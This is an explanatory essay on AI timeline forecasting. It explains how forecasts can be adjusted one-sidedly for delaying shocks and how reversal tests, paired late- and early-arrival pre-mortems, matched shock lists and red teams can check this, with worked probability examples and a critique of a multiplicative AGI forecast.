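# Reversal Tests and Structured Elicitation of Accelerating Scenarios for AI Timelines

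## What a timeline forecast contains and how its adjustments can become one-sided

An AI timeline forecast is an estimate of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. Some forecasters ask about transformative AI, which would change society roughly as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Others ask about artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually a system that can do most of the mental work people do for pay, or about a narrower milestone such as the automation of AI research. Forecasters have no past cases to count, so they typically extend a trend, such as the rise in benchmark scores, and then adjust the result for events that the trend leaves out, like a war that cuts off the supply of chips or a law that restricts large training runs.

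Both of those events would push arrival later. A forecaster may think carefully about such delays and hardly at all about events that would bring AI sooner. Four procedures can expose or correct this imbalance: reversal tests, paired exercises in imagining a late and an early arrival, matched lists of delaying and accelerating events, and red-teaming. Most of the relevant experiments were on project planning and short-range forecasting, so their implications for AI timelines are largely inferred.

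### The arrival distribution

A single date leaves out most of what a forecaster believes. An arrival distribution includes more, because it gives the forecaster's probability that a defined level of AI will arrive in each possible year. For example, an invented forecaster writes down these running totals at the end of 2026.

| Arrival by the end of | Probability |
|---|---|
| 2028 | 10% |
| 2030 | 25% |
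| 2034 | 50% |
| 2040 | 70% |
| 2060 | 90% |

The median is 2034, the year in which the running total reaches 50%. The 10th percentile is 2028 and the 90th is 2060. The last 10% covers arrival after 2060 and no arrival at all. The table shows the probability of arrival by a given year, such as 25% by the end of 2030. Subtracting one total from another gives the probability for the years between them, such as 25% for 2031 through 2034.

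The median lies six years after the 10th percentile, while the 90th percentile lies 26 years after the median. This long right tail is normal, because arrival cannot happen in the past and could take a very long time. An even-handed forecaster can produce such a skew, so it does not show that the adjustments were unfair. A symmetrical distribution would not show that they were fair either, because a forecaster who ignored every accelerating event could still produce one.

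Published figures often carry a condition that changes their meaning. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 of AI experts and of superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments. The median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. On the condition that it does arrive by then, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% probability by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying through by 0.8 gives about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the unconditional median falls some way after the headline year of 2050. (This is rough: the product of two panel medians need not match what any one expert thinks.)

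### How far current forecasts differ

The institute's panel used a demanding definition of AGI, a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Panelists forecast when most of the panel would agree that such a system exists. Superforecasters gave a median of 2047 on the same terms.

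Forecasts on Metaculus, a website that pools predictions from the public, were much earlier in February 2026, with a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and 50% by 2033, according to *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Metaculus uses yet another definition of AGI, which 80,000 Hours considers too strict because it requires general robotic abilities, and too loose because it doesn't require long stretches of independent work or new scientific insight.

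The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast two milestones, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human team in the world with no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, will arrive before 2028.

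So one group gives about even odds by a date when the median expert in the other survey saw very little chance of AGI. A laxer definition cannot explain this gap, because Top-Expert-Dominating AI is the more capable of the two systems, although the institute's question adds a cost limit, commercial release and the agreement of a panel. Timing explains some of the gap, because the institute's respondents answered six months earlier, before the research group METR published a report on 5 November about the pace of AI development at Anthropic. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company and concluded that progress there was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes the report as the most influential new evidence behind the shorter forecasts, but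 adds that Anthropic redacted the most important data, so few outsiders can check it.

People who read the same report still disagree. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under". Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, is more doubtful. He argues that extra computing power for experiments could account for much of the speed-up that others credit to AI labour. He adds that evidence about automating AI research has no bearing on whether the resulting systems would surpass experts in every other field. He says this is the step that people with long timelines dispute.

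Medians also move quickly. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that in about three months Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028 for an Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. Medians can also move later, as the Metaculus median did by two years in the year to February 2026.

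### Baseline pace and shocks

The baseline pace is the rate of progress that a forecaster assumes before adjusting for special events. A forecaster might assume, for example, that AI will keep improving at its average rate of the past two years. A delaying shock is an event outside the baseline that would make arrival later, such as a blockade that stops shipments of advanced chips for two years. An accelerating shock is one that would make arrival earlier, such as a new training method that reaches the same ability with a tenth of the computing power.

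Choosing the baseline requires judgment, and errors in it can outweigh any later adjustment. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) explains that in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would last or progress would return to the older, slower trend, so he often forecast halfway between the two. The faster trend continued. The choice of measure matters as much as the choice of period. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks in real research work than extrapolated benchmarks predict, and that this gap is still growing. A forecaster who accepts this argument will start from a slower baseline.

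The same event can also be a shock for one forecaster and part of the baseline for another. AI that speeds up AI research is the important case. Lifland and colleagues extend the recent rate of progress in a straight line, with no further acceleration from automation, and get a Superhuman AI Researcher in July or September 2027, depending on how they treat uncertainty in the inputs. Their fuller model includes the feedback from automation, and its median is February 2027 when they keep only the runs that match their reading of METR's estimate. Automation accounts for only part of the difference, since those runs also tend to start from more capable systems. A forecaster who begins with the straight line may reasonably add automation as an accelerating shock, but adding it to the fuller model would count it twice.

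### How an adjustment becomes one-sided

The imbalance can be unintentional, and it often starts with how a question is worded. Suppose a forecaster presents a median of 2034 and a colleague asks what could go wrong. Most people take this to mean what could make it take longer. The group spends an hour on that question, no one asks what could make it happen sooner, and the meeting notes list only delays.

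Causes of delay are also easier to name than causes of acceleration. War, regulation, recession and chip shortages have all happened before and are easy to picture. An accelerating shock is often a discovery, and anyone who could describe it precisely would be close to making it. "Some unknown improvement in training" therefore looks weak on a list next to "an invasion of Taiwan", even if the two deserve the same probability.

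A forecaster may reasonably make no separate adjustment for future breakthroughs because the trend line already reflects past ones. But the trend also reflects past recessions, export controls and failed training runs. A forecaster who treats ordinary good luck as part of the baseline but adjusts separately for ordinary bad luck has adjusted the forecast in only one direction.

Researchers can ask forecasters about acceleration directly. In a pilot survey, METR (2025) asked experts and superforecasters how likely a three-fold acceleration of AI progress was. Assuming evaluations showed AI outperforming human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, the median answers were 20.5% for experts and 18% for superforecasters. These probabilities are not negligible, and a discussion confined to delays would have missed them.

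This is grounds for suspicion, but it doesn't show that any particular forecast is wrong, because a one-sided adjustment can be correct. For example, the figures from Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, while their fuller model already includes the speed-up from automation. Zvi points out that AI companies or governments might act together to limit the pace, which would lengthen the timelines. A reader who wants a forecast of what will actually happen therefore has to add the chance of a slowdown, and this adjustment only lengthens the timelines because the baseline left that possibility out.

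There is some recent evidence that forecasters' timelines are too long. Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with events and found that superforecasters, the public and AI experts had all expected slower progress than occurred, while the leaders of AI companies had been a little too optimistic. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, experts expected that by the end of 2026 AI would be able to complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take humans up to 3.4 hours. By 8 May, with the survey still open, METR had measured a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. But forecasts that were too slow are weak evidence that forecasters neglect accelerating shocks in particular. Todd blames his own misses mainly on his choice of trend and on misreading how benchmark scores grow, and mentions only in passing that he gave too little weight to further acceleration.

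Tadepalli, by contrast, thinks people are now updating too quickly towards early arrival, and he calls their updates "suspiciously asymmetric". A useful check for one-sidedness has to be able to detect errors in either direction.

### Four procedures and four possible effects

Each procedure starts from different material and leaves the forecaster with something different.

- A reversal test takes one adjustment and the reason for it, asks the forecaster whether the judgment would hold if the direction of the change or the evidence were reversed, and produces a decision to keep, resize or drop the adjustment.
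- Late-arrival and early-arrival exercises take a finished forecast, ask people to suppose that AI arrived much later and then much earlier than it implied, and produce two sets of explanations; they adapt the pre-mortem, in which people assume that a plan failed and explain why, and its counterpart for success, the pre-parade.
- Matched shock lists take an agreed baseline, put the same prompts to people about delays and accelerations with the same space for answers, and produce two lists in comparable detail.
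- A red team, meaning people whose job is to find faults in a forecast, takes the distribution along with its written reasoning and produces objections that the forecaster must answer or accept.

Any of these might affect the invented forecaster with the 2034 median in one of four ways. It might lengthen the list of reasons without changing any numbers, so that someone who had named five delays and one accelerating event now names five of each. It might shift the median, perhaps to 2032. It might widen the distribution, moving the 10th percentile to 2027 and the 90th to 2070 while the median stays at 2034. Or it might make the forecast more accurate.

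One of these effects can occur without the others. A group can write a good list of accelerating shocks and correctly decide that all of them are too improbable to matter. A median can shift away from the truth, and a wider distribution is an improvement only if the old one was too narrow. The group can count reasons and compare medians on the day of the exercise, but it can't assess accuracy until outcomes are known and it has a way to score the forecasts against them.

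### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives 30% to each of 100 events and about 30 of them occur, they are well calibrated at that level. Calibration alone does not make forecasts useful. A person who knows only that 30% of such events occur can say "30%" every time and be perfectly calibrated without helping anyone tell the likely events from the unlikely ones.

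The Brier score measures accuracy more fully. For a yes-or-no question, it is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. The invented forecaster gave 25% to arrival by the end of 2030. The score is (0.25 − 0)² = 0.0625 if AI at the defined level has not arrived by then, and (0.25 − 1)² = 0.5625 if it has. A forecaster who says 50% gets 0.25 either way.

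The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters expect their best score when they report the probability they believe. For a forecaster who believes *p* and reports *q*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². The first term does not depend on the report, and the second is zero only when *q* equals *p*. If the forecaster believes 25% but reports 10% to look cautious, the expected score worsens from 0.1875 to 0.21.

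Forecasts of arrival are hard to score because arrival happens at most once, perhaps decades from now, and a single outcome cannot establish calibration. Forecasters can instead score nearer questions, such as those on benchmarks or company revenue, but the outcomes tend to share a cause. Todd checked five of his formal forecasts and found that three outcomes fell inside his intervals, while the other two forecasts were much too slow. Since faster AI progress would push most of those measures up together, he can learn less about his calibration from these five results than he could from five unrelated questions.

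## Checking each adjustment by reversing its direction

The reversal test comes from a dispute in applied ethics about raising human intelligence. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) asked whether people who opposed safe cognitive enhancement had good reasons or simply preferred things as they were. They define status quo bias as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the existing state of affairs, and they cite experiments suggesting that it is common. In one, researchers asked Californian electricity customers to choose among six combinations of reliability and price. Of the customers with very reliable service, 60.2% chose what they already had, and 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that a second group had. In that second group, 58.3% chose to keep their unreliable service and 5.8% chose the reliable one.

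### How the original test works

The test needs a quantity that can rise or fall by degrees, such as average intelligence. If someone claims that raising it would have bad consequences overall, the tester asks whether lowering it would be good. Most opponents of enhancement would say no, which commits them to the view that the present level is a local optimum, where a small change in either direction makes things worse.

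Only a few of a parameter's possible values are local optima, so it would be a coincidence if today's value were one. Bostrom and Ord conclude that the burden of proof shifts to anyone who rejects both an increase and a decrease. If that person cannot explain why the present value is the best one nearby, we have reason to suspect status quo bias.

Bostrom and Ord discuss four explanations that might meet the burden of justification. Evolution may have tuned the parameter, as it probably did the ratio of heart size to body size. The harms of the transition may outweigh the benefits of the better value. The change may risk large losses for small gains. It may also turn people into different people, so that nobody who exists now benefits. They argue that none of these explanations succeeds for intelligence, but accept that a person could reasonably refuse to make everyone four inches taller,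 because clothes, buildings and vehicles fit present heights and extra height has no obvious benefit. They add that the test is less conclusive for very large changes, since a wide interval is more likely to contain an optimum than a narrow one.

The double reversal test includes those costs and risks in the judgment. Suppose a chemical in the water supply will cause mild brain damage, and a permanent gene therapy would raise intelligence just enough to cancel the harm. Taking the therapy seems clearly right. Years later the chemical begins to disappear, and intelligence will rise above its old level unless someone intervenes. Putting the chemical back would be absurd. But letting it disappear has the same result as enhancing people who were never exposed, so anyone who accepts both judgments has a strong reason to favour enhancement even without the chemical.

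### Why forecasts need a different argument

All of this concerns what is desirable, whereas a forecaster does not choose an arrival date. The argument from coincidence fails when applied directly to a forecast, because a best estimate is supposed to be a local optimum. Under a proper scoring rule, the forecaster expects a worse score after shifting a probability either way, so refusing to move the median in either direction is not suspicious.

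The case for using reversal on timelines therefore has to rest on the adjustments. Suppose the baseline date is the average over all possible futures, lucky and unlucky. Expected delays and expected accelerations around that date must then cancel, and any net adjustment is a mistake. More often the baseline is the date on which AI would arrive if nothing unusual happened. In that case

expected date = baseline date + expected delay − expected acceleration

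and the last two terms need not cancel. But a forecaster who fills in only the delay has set the acceleration to zero. Zero may be right, but it is an estimate like any other and needs a reason. (The sum works for averages. Medians do not add up so neatly, although leaving out one side distorts them too.)

In *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, Clarke (2016) argues that Bostrom and Ord need to modify their account of the reversal test and clarify the burden of proof. He also argues that they overlook one way of meeting that burden, and that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than they think.

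The worry about the burden of proof carries over to timelines. It is not obvious what forecasters must justify if they list five delays and no accelerations. A modest requirement seems defensible, which is that they either give the opposite of each delay a probability or explain why it deserves almost none. The overlooked way of meeting the burden is less relevant, because it defends a preference for the status quo and a forecast is not a preference. Clarke's point about the test's range applies more strongly to timelines than to ethics, because wars and laws are not positions on a continuous scale and some have no clear opposite.

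### Reversing the event

The forecaster starts with a delaying shock that is already in the forecast and writes down its probability, how long a delay it would cause, and how it would cause it. For example, a blockade of Taiwan would slow AI by cutting the supply of chips. The forecaster then looks for an event that would push the same quantity the other way, in this case one that made far more chips available than the baseline assumes, and estimates its probability and the size of its effect from separate evidence. Reusing the numbers from the delay would assume that accelerating and delaying shocks balance, which is what the forecaster is trying to check.

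Suppose the invented forecaster with the 2034 median reached that date by adding about a year to the baseline for three shocks. These numbers are also invented.

| Delaying shock | Expected delay | Event of opposite sign | Expected time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A blockade cuts off advanced chips | 10% × 3 years = 0.30 | Chip output grows far beyond current plans | 5% × 2 years = 0.10 |
| A recession cuts investment | 20% × 1 year = 0.20 | A boom raises investment beyond current plans | 15% × 1 year = 0.15 |
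| A law restricts large training runs | 15% × 4 years = 0.60 | Governments repeal existing restrictions | 20% × 3 months = 0.05 |

The delays add up to 1.1 years and the opposite events save 0.3, which leaves a net delay of 0.8 years. The law on training runs accounts for 0.55 years of the net delay, or about two-thirds, because governments have no existing restrictions to repeal. This forecaster was a little one-sided but mostly right.

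Someone with a very early forecast should run the same check starting from the accelerating shocks. In both cases, the forecaster has to leave out whatever the baseline trend already reflects, to avoid counting past shocks twice. The check also misses accelerating shocks, such as a new training method, that are not the opposite of something on the list, so it can't replace collecting full lists of both kinds.

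The double reversal test has a rough counterpart for events that are later reversed. Suppose a forecaster adds a year to their timeline when a government bans exports of advanced chips. If the government lifts the ban two months later, the forecaster should remove most of that year, keeping only enough to account for the time already lost and any lasting damage. A forecaster who keeps the whole year has counted the ban as a reason for delay but ignored its removal.

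### Reversing the evidence

Forecasters can also reverse the evidence that led to an adjustment. For example, METR reported faster progress at Anthropic in November. A forecaster who moved their median a year earlier after reading the report can ask whether they would have moved it a year later if the same researchers had done the same work, accepted the same redactions, and found no speed-up. If they would have dismissed that report because outsiders could not check the data, the same objection applies to the real one. The test also applies to a sceptic who dismissed the real report but would have welcomed the imaginary one.

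The two movements do not have to be equal. A forecaster's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold after seeing the evidence, weighted by how likely each result is. Say that the invented forecaster, who gives 25% to arrival by the end of 2030, thinks a coming study is 80% likely to find a speed-up and would raise the 25% to 28% if it did. A study that found none would then have to lower it to 13%, because

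0.8 × 28% + 0.2 × 13% = 25%.

The forecaster is consistent even though the expected result moves the forecast by three points and the surprising one moves it by 12. Jumping to 37% on the expected result would be inconsistent, because the surprising result would then have to push the probability below zero. So before criticizing someone's updates as lopsided, a critic needs to know which result they expected.

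Psychologists have tested a very similar question, though not on forecasts. In *Considering the Opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) gave supporters and opponents of capital punishment two studies to read, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it does not. Participants given no special instructions rated the study that agreed with them as better and became more extreme in their views. Asking people to be as fair and unbiased as possible did not fix this. The bias largely disappeared when the researchers told other participants to ask themselves, at each step, whether they would have rated the same study the same way if its results had pointed in the other direction. In a second experiment, on how people test a hunch about someone's personality, prompts to consider the opposite again worked better than appeals to fairness.

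Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, tested people on two-choice general-knowledge questions, on which people tend to be overconfident. In the first experiment, participants who listed reasons for and against both answers before choosing one stated more appropriate confidence. In the second, participants chose an answer and then wrote one reason supporting it, one reason against it, or one of each. Of these, only writing a reason against the answer brought confidence closer to accuracy.

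The capital punishment experiment matches the method better, because participants applied the same reversal to a piece of evidence. However, the researchers measured even-handedness, not whether beliefs became more accurate. Koriat and colleagues did measure accuracy, but on questions with known answers. Together, the two papers give a forecaster some reason to write down the case against an adjustment, and to ask a specific question about reversal rather than just resolve to be fair. That this habit would make arrival forecasts more accurate is an inference, since both papers studied quite different tasks.

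### A forecast built from necessary steps

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) is an example of how the form of a calculation can leave out one direction of adjustment. The paper, written for a contest run by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, sets a high bar for transformative AGI, requiring AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate the probability of each of ten steps, assuming the earlier ones succeed, and multiply these probabilities.

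Five steps concern technology and production. The paper gives 60% to finding the necessary algorithms, 40% to AI that learns faster than humans, 16% to running costs below $25 an hour for the equivalent of a human worker, 60% to cheap and capable robots, and 46% to a massive increase in the production of chips and power. The product of these five probabilities is about 1.06%.

The other five are the chances of avoiding a derailment. The percentages in the table are the paper's, and the opposite events come from applying the reversal test to them.

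| Possible derailment | Chance of avoiding it | Event of opposite sign |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | 70% | Governments race to build AGI |
| Delay caused by AI itself | 90% | Early AI systems supply key scientific breakthroughs |
| War | 70% | Chip supply grows far beyond current plans |
| Pandemic | 90% | None obvious |
| Severe depression | 95% | A boom pours money into AI |

Multiplying these gives

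0.70 × 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 0.377,

or about a 38% chance of avoiding all five. Multiplying again by 1.06% gives the paper's final figure of 0.4%.

Nothing in the right-hand column of the table can enter this calculation as its own factor, because a probability cannot exceed 1 and so an extra factor cannot raise the product. A depression can be included as a factor of 0.95, but a boom that made AGI more likely would need a factor above 1, such as 1.05. Acceleration can only be included by raising one of the ten existing factors or by adding the probability of a separate route to AGI to the product.

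The authors say they did raise the numbers. In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, one of them agrees that AI able to do AI research more cheaply than people could speed things up enormously. He or she explains that their probabilities for some steps assume progress on the earlier ones and would otherwise be far lower. Without that assumption, for example, their 46% for chips and power would have been "much, much lower".

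He doesn't go higher because twenty years is a short time, easier problems have taken longer, and AI scientists have often been overconfident about the pace of progress. He also expects the first AGIs to be expensive and uneven, and many skills to require slow practice in the real world. He points to self-driving cars, which at the time were learning more slowly than human teenagers despite enormous investment. Finally, he defends the small product as a result of humility, because the authors are unsure about every step and a forecaster needs to be confident about nearly all of them to get a large number.

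A critic in the same discussion objects that the authors make success depend on too many separate conditions. He compares the method to estimating the chance that the sum of five random quantities is above its average by requiring each one to be above its own average. If the quantities are independent and symmetrical, this gives 1 in 32, but the right answer is 1 in 2. One of the authors replies that they multiplied conditional probabilities, which account for steps that tend to succeed together.

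That reply addresses correlation but does not answer the objection. Conditional probabilities give the correct chance that all five quantities are above average, but this is the wrong thing to calculate if a large surplus in one can make up for a shortfall in another. Unusually efficient algorithms, for instance, might make a huge increase in chip production unnecessary. The critic concedes that the authors allow for some of these trade-offs, since they consider AI much more efficient than the brain when they estimate running costs.

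Another critic estimated the effect of including the missing direction. He proposed three events that might "rerail" progress in a world that would otherwise miss 2043: an international race to AGI, scientific breakthroughs from an expensive early AGI, and an economic boom that floods AI with investment. If each has a 5% chance, the chance of at least one rerailment is about 14%, and he calculated a new total probability of roughly 14%. At 1% each, the total is about 3%. One author replied that they had not explicitly given those scenarios any probability, that doing so would be very reasonable, and that it leads to much higher numbers.

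The critic's sum is too generous, because it lets a rerailed world escape every derailment. If *r* is the chance that an accelerating shock puts an off-track world on track, and such worlds face the same derailments as any other, then

probability of AGI by 2043 = (0.0106 + 0.9894*r*) × 0.377.

The answer is 5.7% with the critic's 5% for each event, and 1.5% with 1% for each. The paper's headline of less than 1% holds only if *r* is below about 1.6%. That is a strong claim about all accelerating shocks over 20 years, and the paper never states it explicitly.

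*r* might be small. The critic himself pointed out that if the first five steps really have only a 1% chance, most worlds miss 2043 by decades and the few that succeed barely make it, which would make derailing much easier than rerailing. The derailment figures also matter less than they seem to, because setting all five to 100% only raises the answer from 0.4% to 1.06%. Most of the disagreement between the authors and their critics is therefore about the first five steps.

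An appendix to the paper lists 20 scenarios without transformative AGI by 2043 and two with it. This imbalance doesn't show whether the authors neglected acceleration, because at a probability of 0.4%, a proportional list would have about 250 failures for each success. The form of the calculation and the author's reply are much better evidence that they did.

The rerailment exchange is also the closest thing to a published use of the reversal test on AI timelines, though the critic did not call it that. No published AI timeline appears to apply Bostrom and Ord's test by name. The idea has at least spread beyond the dispute about intelligence, since the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Reversal test* cites works on therapeutic forgetting, intuitions about thought experiments and habits of rationality.

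### When failing the test proves nothing

Some shocks have no opposite. A pandemic can close laboratories and factories for a year, but no opposite event doubles their capacity, and a year without a pandemic is already part of the baseline. So a forecaster who includes pandemics but can't name a matching acceleration has not made a mistake.

In other cases the opposite adjustment exists, but the baseline already includes it. For example, the AI Futures Project's fuller model already includes acceleration, so a reader can add the chance of a slowdown without adding a matching acceleration.

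Accelerating shocks are also limited because they can't move arrival earlier than the present. At the end of 2026, a forecast of 2034 can be at most eight years too late, while a long war or a lasting treaty could delay arrival by decades. Accelerating and delaying shocks can therefore be equally likely but differ in effect, and the imbalance grows as the median gets closer. The reversal test is most informative for small adjustments, such as a few months added for a recession, where an event of similar size in the other direction is easy to imagine. Bostrom and Ord found a similar limit with large changes to a parameter.

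Failing to think of an opposite event is different from having a reason to believe there isn't one. The forecaster in the pandemic case can explain why the opposite is missing. Saying only that no breakthrough comes to mind doesn't explain why there wouldn't be one, because people can rarely describe a discovery before someone makes it. Passing the reversal test also proves little, since anyone can write down an accelerating shock, give it a 1% probability, and leave the forecast unchanged.

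## Imagining a late arrival and an early arrival

Reversing the shocks already in a forecast doesn't reveal the ones nobody thought to include. To look for those, a forecaster can suppose that AI has already arrived, on a date they considered unlikely, and work out how that happened. This adapts the pre-mortem, an exercise the psychologist Gary Klein devised for project teams.

### The pre-mortem and its counterpart

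In *Performing a Project Premortem*, Klein (2007) describes a typical session. After a briefing on the plan, the leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly. Everyone spends a few minutes alone writing down every reason they can think of for the failure, especially those they would normally be too polite to raise. Starting with the project manager, each person in turn reads out a different reason until the group has recorded them all. Later the manager looks through the list for ways to strengthen the plan.

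In a pre-mortem, people explain what did go wrong rather than what might, as they would in an ordinary critique, and Klein thinks this makes it safer to speak. He describes a session on software for planning air campaigns, in which a man who had been silent through a long kickoff meeting said that one algorithm would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a much faster shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it.

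McDermott (2023), in a blog post for the research organisation MITRE, recalls Klein demonstrating the problem at a class in 2022. When he asked for comments on the agenda, nobody spoke, though she had noticed some oddities in it. Her tips from the class include asking people to picture the failure in a crystal ball, giving them two minutes to write, and insisting on specific causes.

The paired version comes from Bob Sutton's book *Scaling Up Excellence*, which the blog Farnam Street excerpts. The leader asks everyone to imagine that a year has passed, then tells half the team that the project was a disaster and the other half that it was a great success. Each person writes a list or a story alone. The failure group then reads its answers aloud, followed by the success group. Researchers call the success half a pre-parade or a promortem.

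Sutton explains part of the method's appeal by citing the organisational theorist Karl Weick, who argues that people find it much easier to imagine the detailed causes of one outcome than to imagine several and explain each. Treating an event as settled also makes it seem more likely, so people pay it more attention. This helps a manager who wants a team to take risks seriously, but it is a problem for anyone estimating a probability.

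### Running the exercise on an arrival forecast

On a timeline, each participant should imagine both outcomes instead of being assigned one. The steps below adapt Klein's procedure.

1. Each person records their arrival distribution, the definition of AI it refers to, and the baseline pace, so that they can see later what the exercise changed.
2. The group picks one date well after the 90th percentile and one before the 10th. The invented forecaster from the earlier sections, whose 10th percentile is 2028 and whose 90th is 2060, might choose 2075 and October 2027.
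3. The leader states the late date as a fact: "It is 2076. AI that meets our definition arrived last year. Why did it take so long?" Everyone writes causes alone for ten minutes.
4. The leader does the same for the early date, with the same time and the same space on the page.
5. People read their causes aloud one at a time, and someone records them in two separate lists.
6. Each person revises their distribution alone and notes which cause changed which number.

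The prompts should give the date and nothing else. A leader who mentions "the breakthrough of 2027" has already supplied a cause.

A specific date also rules out vague answers. If the leader says only that AI came "much sooner than expected", people can write "a breakthrough" and stop. At the end of 2026, October 2027 is less than a year away, too soon for anyone to build new chip factories, so the causes must already be at work. Perhaps a company has automated more of its research than outsiders realise, or the definition is easier to meet than it looks. By contrast, 2075 leaves time for several wars, a treaty and a long stagnation. The early list may well be shorter for this reason alone, so a short list is poor evidence that the group neglected acceleration. If October 2027 produces almost nothing, the group can try a date closer to the 10th percentile, such as mid-2028.

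Writing alone prevents the first speaker from setting the direction for everyone else. It also shows how many people thought of a cause independently. *Identifying and Addressing Risks in the Early Design of a Sociotechnical System* (Bettin, Steelman and colleagues, 2022) describes a six-person team designing a tutoring service for people new to computers. After two minutes of silent writing, each member gave their top reason for failure, and the others raised their hands if they had written it too. A forecasting group could do the same. If five of six people wrote down a blockade of Taiwan, their forecasts probably include it already. A cause that only one person wrote down is more likely to be missing from the others' forecasts.

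The same team ran two pre-mortems back to back, which Bettin and colleagues call unusual, and finished both in about an hour and a half. The first produced 17 distinct failures and the second 13. The team imagined failure both times, but in different parts of the service, so we can't tell from the drop whether people tire in the second half of a paired exercise. In case they do, half the group can start with the late date and half with the early one. If those who began with the early date end up with a median of 2031 and the others with 2036, the order of the prompts has probably affected the answers. A forecaster working alone can do the two halves on different days.

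### When a new cause should change the numbers

Thinking of a plausible cause is not enough to justify a higher probability. Suppose the invented forecaster gives 5% to arrival by the end of 2027, and in the early-arrival exercise writes that automated research worked far better than the baseline assumes. They then estimate a 20% chance of this happening, and a 40% chance that AI would arrive by the end of 2027 if it did. Multiplying gives

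0.20 × 0.40 = 8%,

which is more than the 5% they gave to arrival by that date from all causes together. At least one of the three numbers has to change. If they instead think the cause has only a 5% chance of happening, the product is 2%. This fits inside the original 5%, so the forecast can stay as it was.

Given that AI arrived by the end of 2027, the chance that automated research was at work is 2% divided by 5%, or 40%. This number is not evidence that AI will arrive early, though it is easy to mistake for it, because it would still be 40% if both probabilities were a hundred times smaller. A cause can therefore be an excellent explanation of an early arrival without making one likely.

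The early half of the exercise had already been suggested in an online discussion of pre-mortems, as a cure for overconfident pessimism. A person who is sure that a technology won't exist within 50 years supposes that it exists in 20 and asks how we got it. Another participant replied that pretending to look back from the future had never given them a new thought. No experiment appears to have tested the paired exercise on AI timelines, so the evidence has to come from plans and short-range predictions.

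### What the pre-mortem experiments measured

Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989) found in *Back to the Future* that people who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. They did not assess the quality of the reasons. Klein cited the paper for the claim that people who picture an event as already over become 30% better at correctly working out why it happened, which Collins corrects in *The premortem*. The Journal of Accountancy quotes the researchers' more cautious view that looking back in this way might improve decision-making.

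So someone who would have listed 10 causes of a late arrival might list 13. The extra three could be the most important causes or padding, and we cannot tell which from the experiment.

Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) measured confidence instead. They asked 178 university students to assess a lockdown plan for the H1N1 flu under one of five conditions. According to Collins, a pre-mortem lowered confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons or only cons. The researchers attributed the effect both to assuming that failure was certain and to focusing on the reasons for failure. When the students then proposed solutions, confidence recovered most in the pre-mortem group.

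Forecasters have no equivalent of that last stage, because they are predicting when AI will arrive rather than trying to fix a plan. Any loss of confidence may therefore last longer for them than it did for the students.

An experiment by Gallop and colleagues (2016) comes closest to measuring whether the reasons were good. They assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six and trained each team in either brainstorming or the pre-mortem. Each team had 45 minutes to find risks in a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously used only a contact fuse. Senior faculty members who did not know which method a team had used scored each risk for creativity and plausibility. A risk counted as a quality risk if it scored above 70 on both. The pre-mortem teams found significantly more quality risks.

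The plan came from a real case, so the panel could also check which teams had named the serious risks that the original planners missed. The pre-mortem teams did better here too. This is encouraging for anyone who wants a longer list of shocks, but the teams did not have to say how probable the risks were, and a team that names more risks will name more of the right ones by chance. The sample is also small, since 101 people make at most 25 teams of that size. Gallop's thesis on this research, *How to Catch a Black Swan*, reports that the pre-mortem was better in three of the hypothesis tests, which suggests it was not better in all of them.

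In a field experiment at Michigan Technological University, 52 army cadets worked in teams on six timed exercises, using a pre-mortem for half and a standard military method of evaluating plans for the other half. With the pre-mortem, they committed fewer fouls and fixated less on one approach, and they took no longer to plan or carry out the task. The experiment measured performance, which is rare in this literature. But the cadets could change their plan in response to what they found, whereas a forecaster can only change the forecast, so the cadets' better performance does not imply that a pre-mortem improves prediction.

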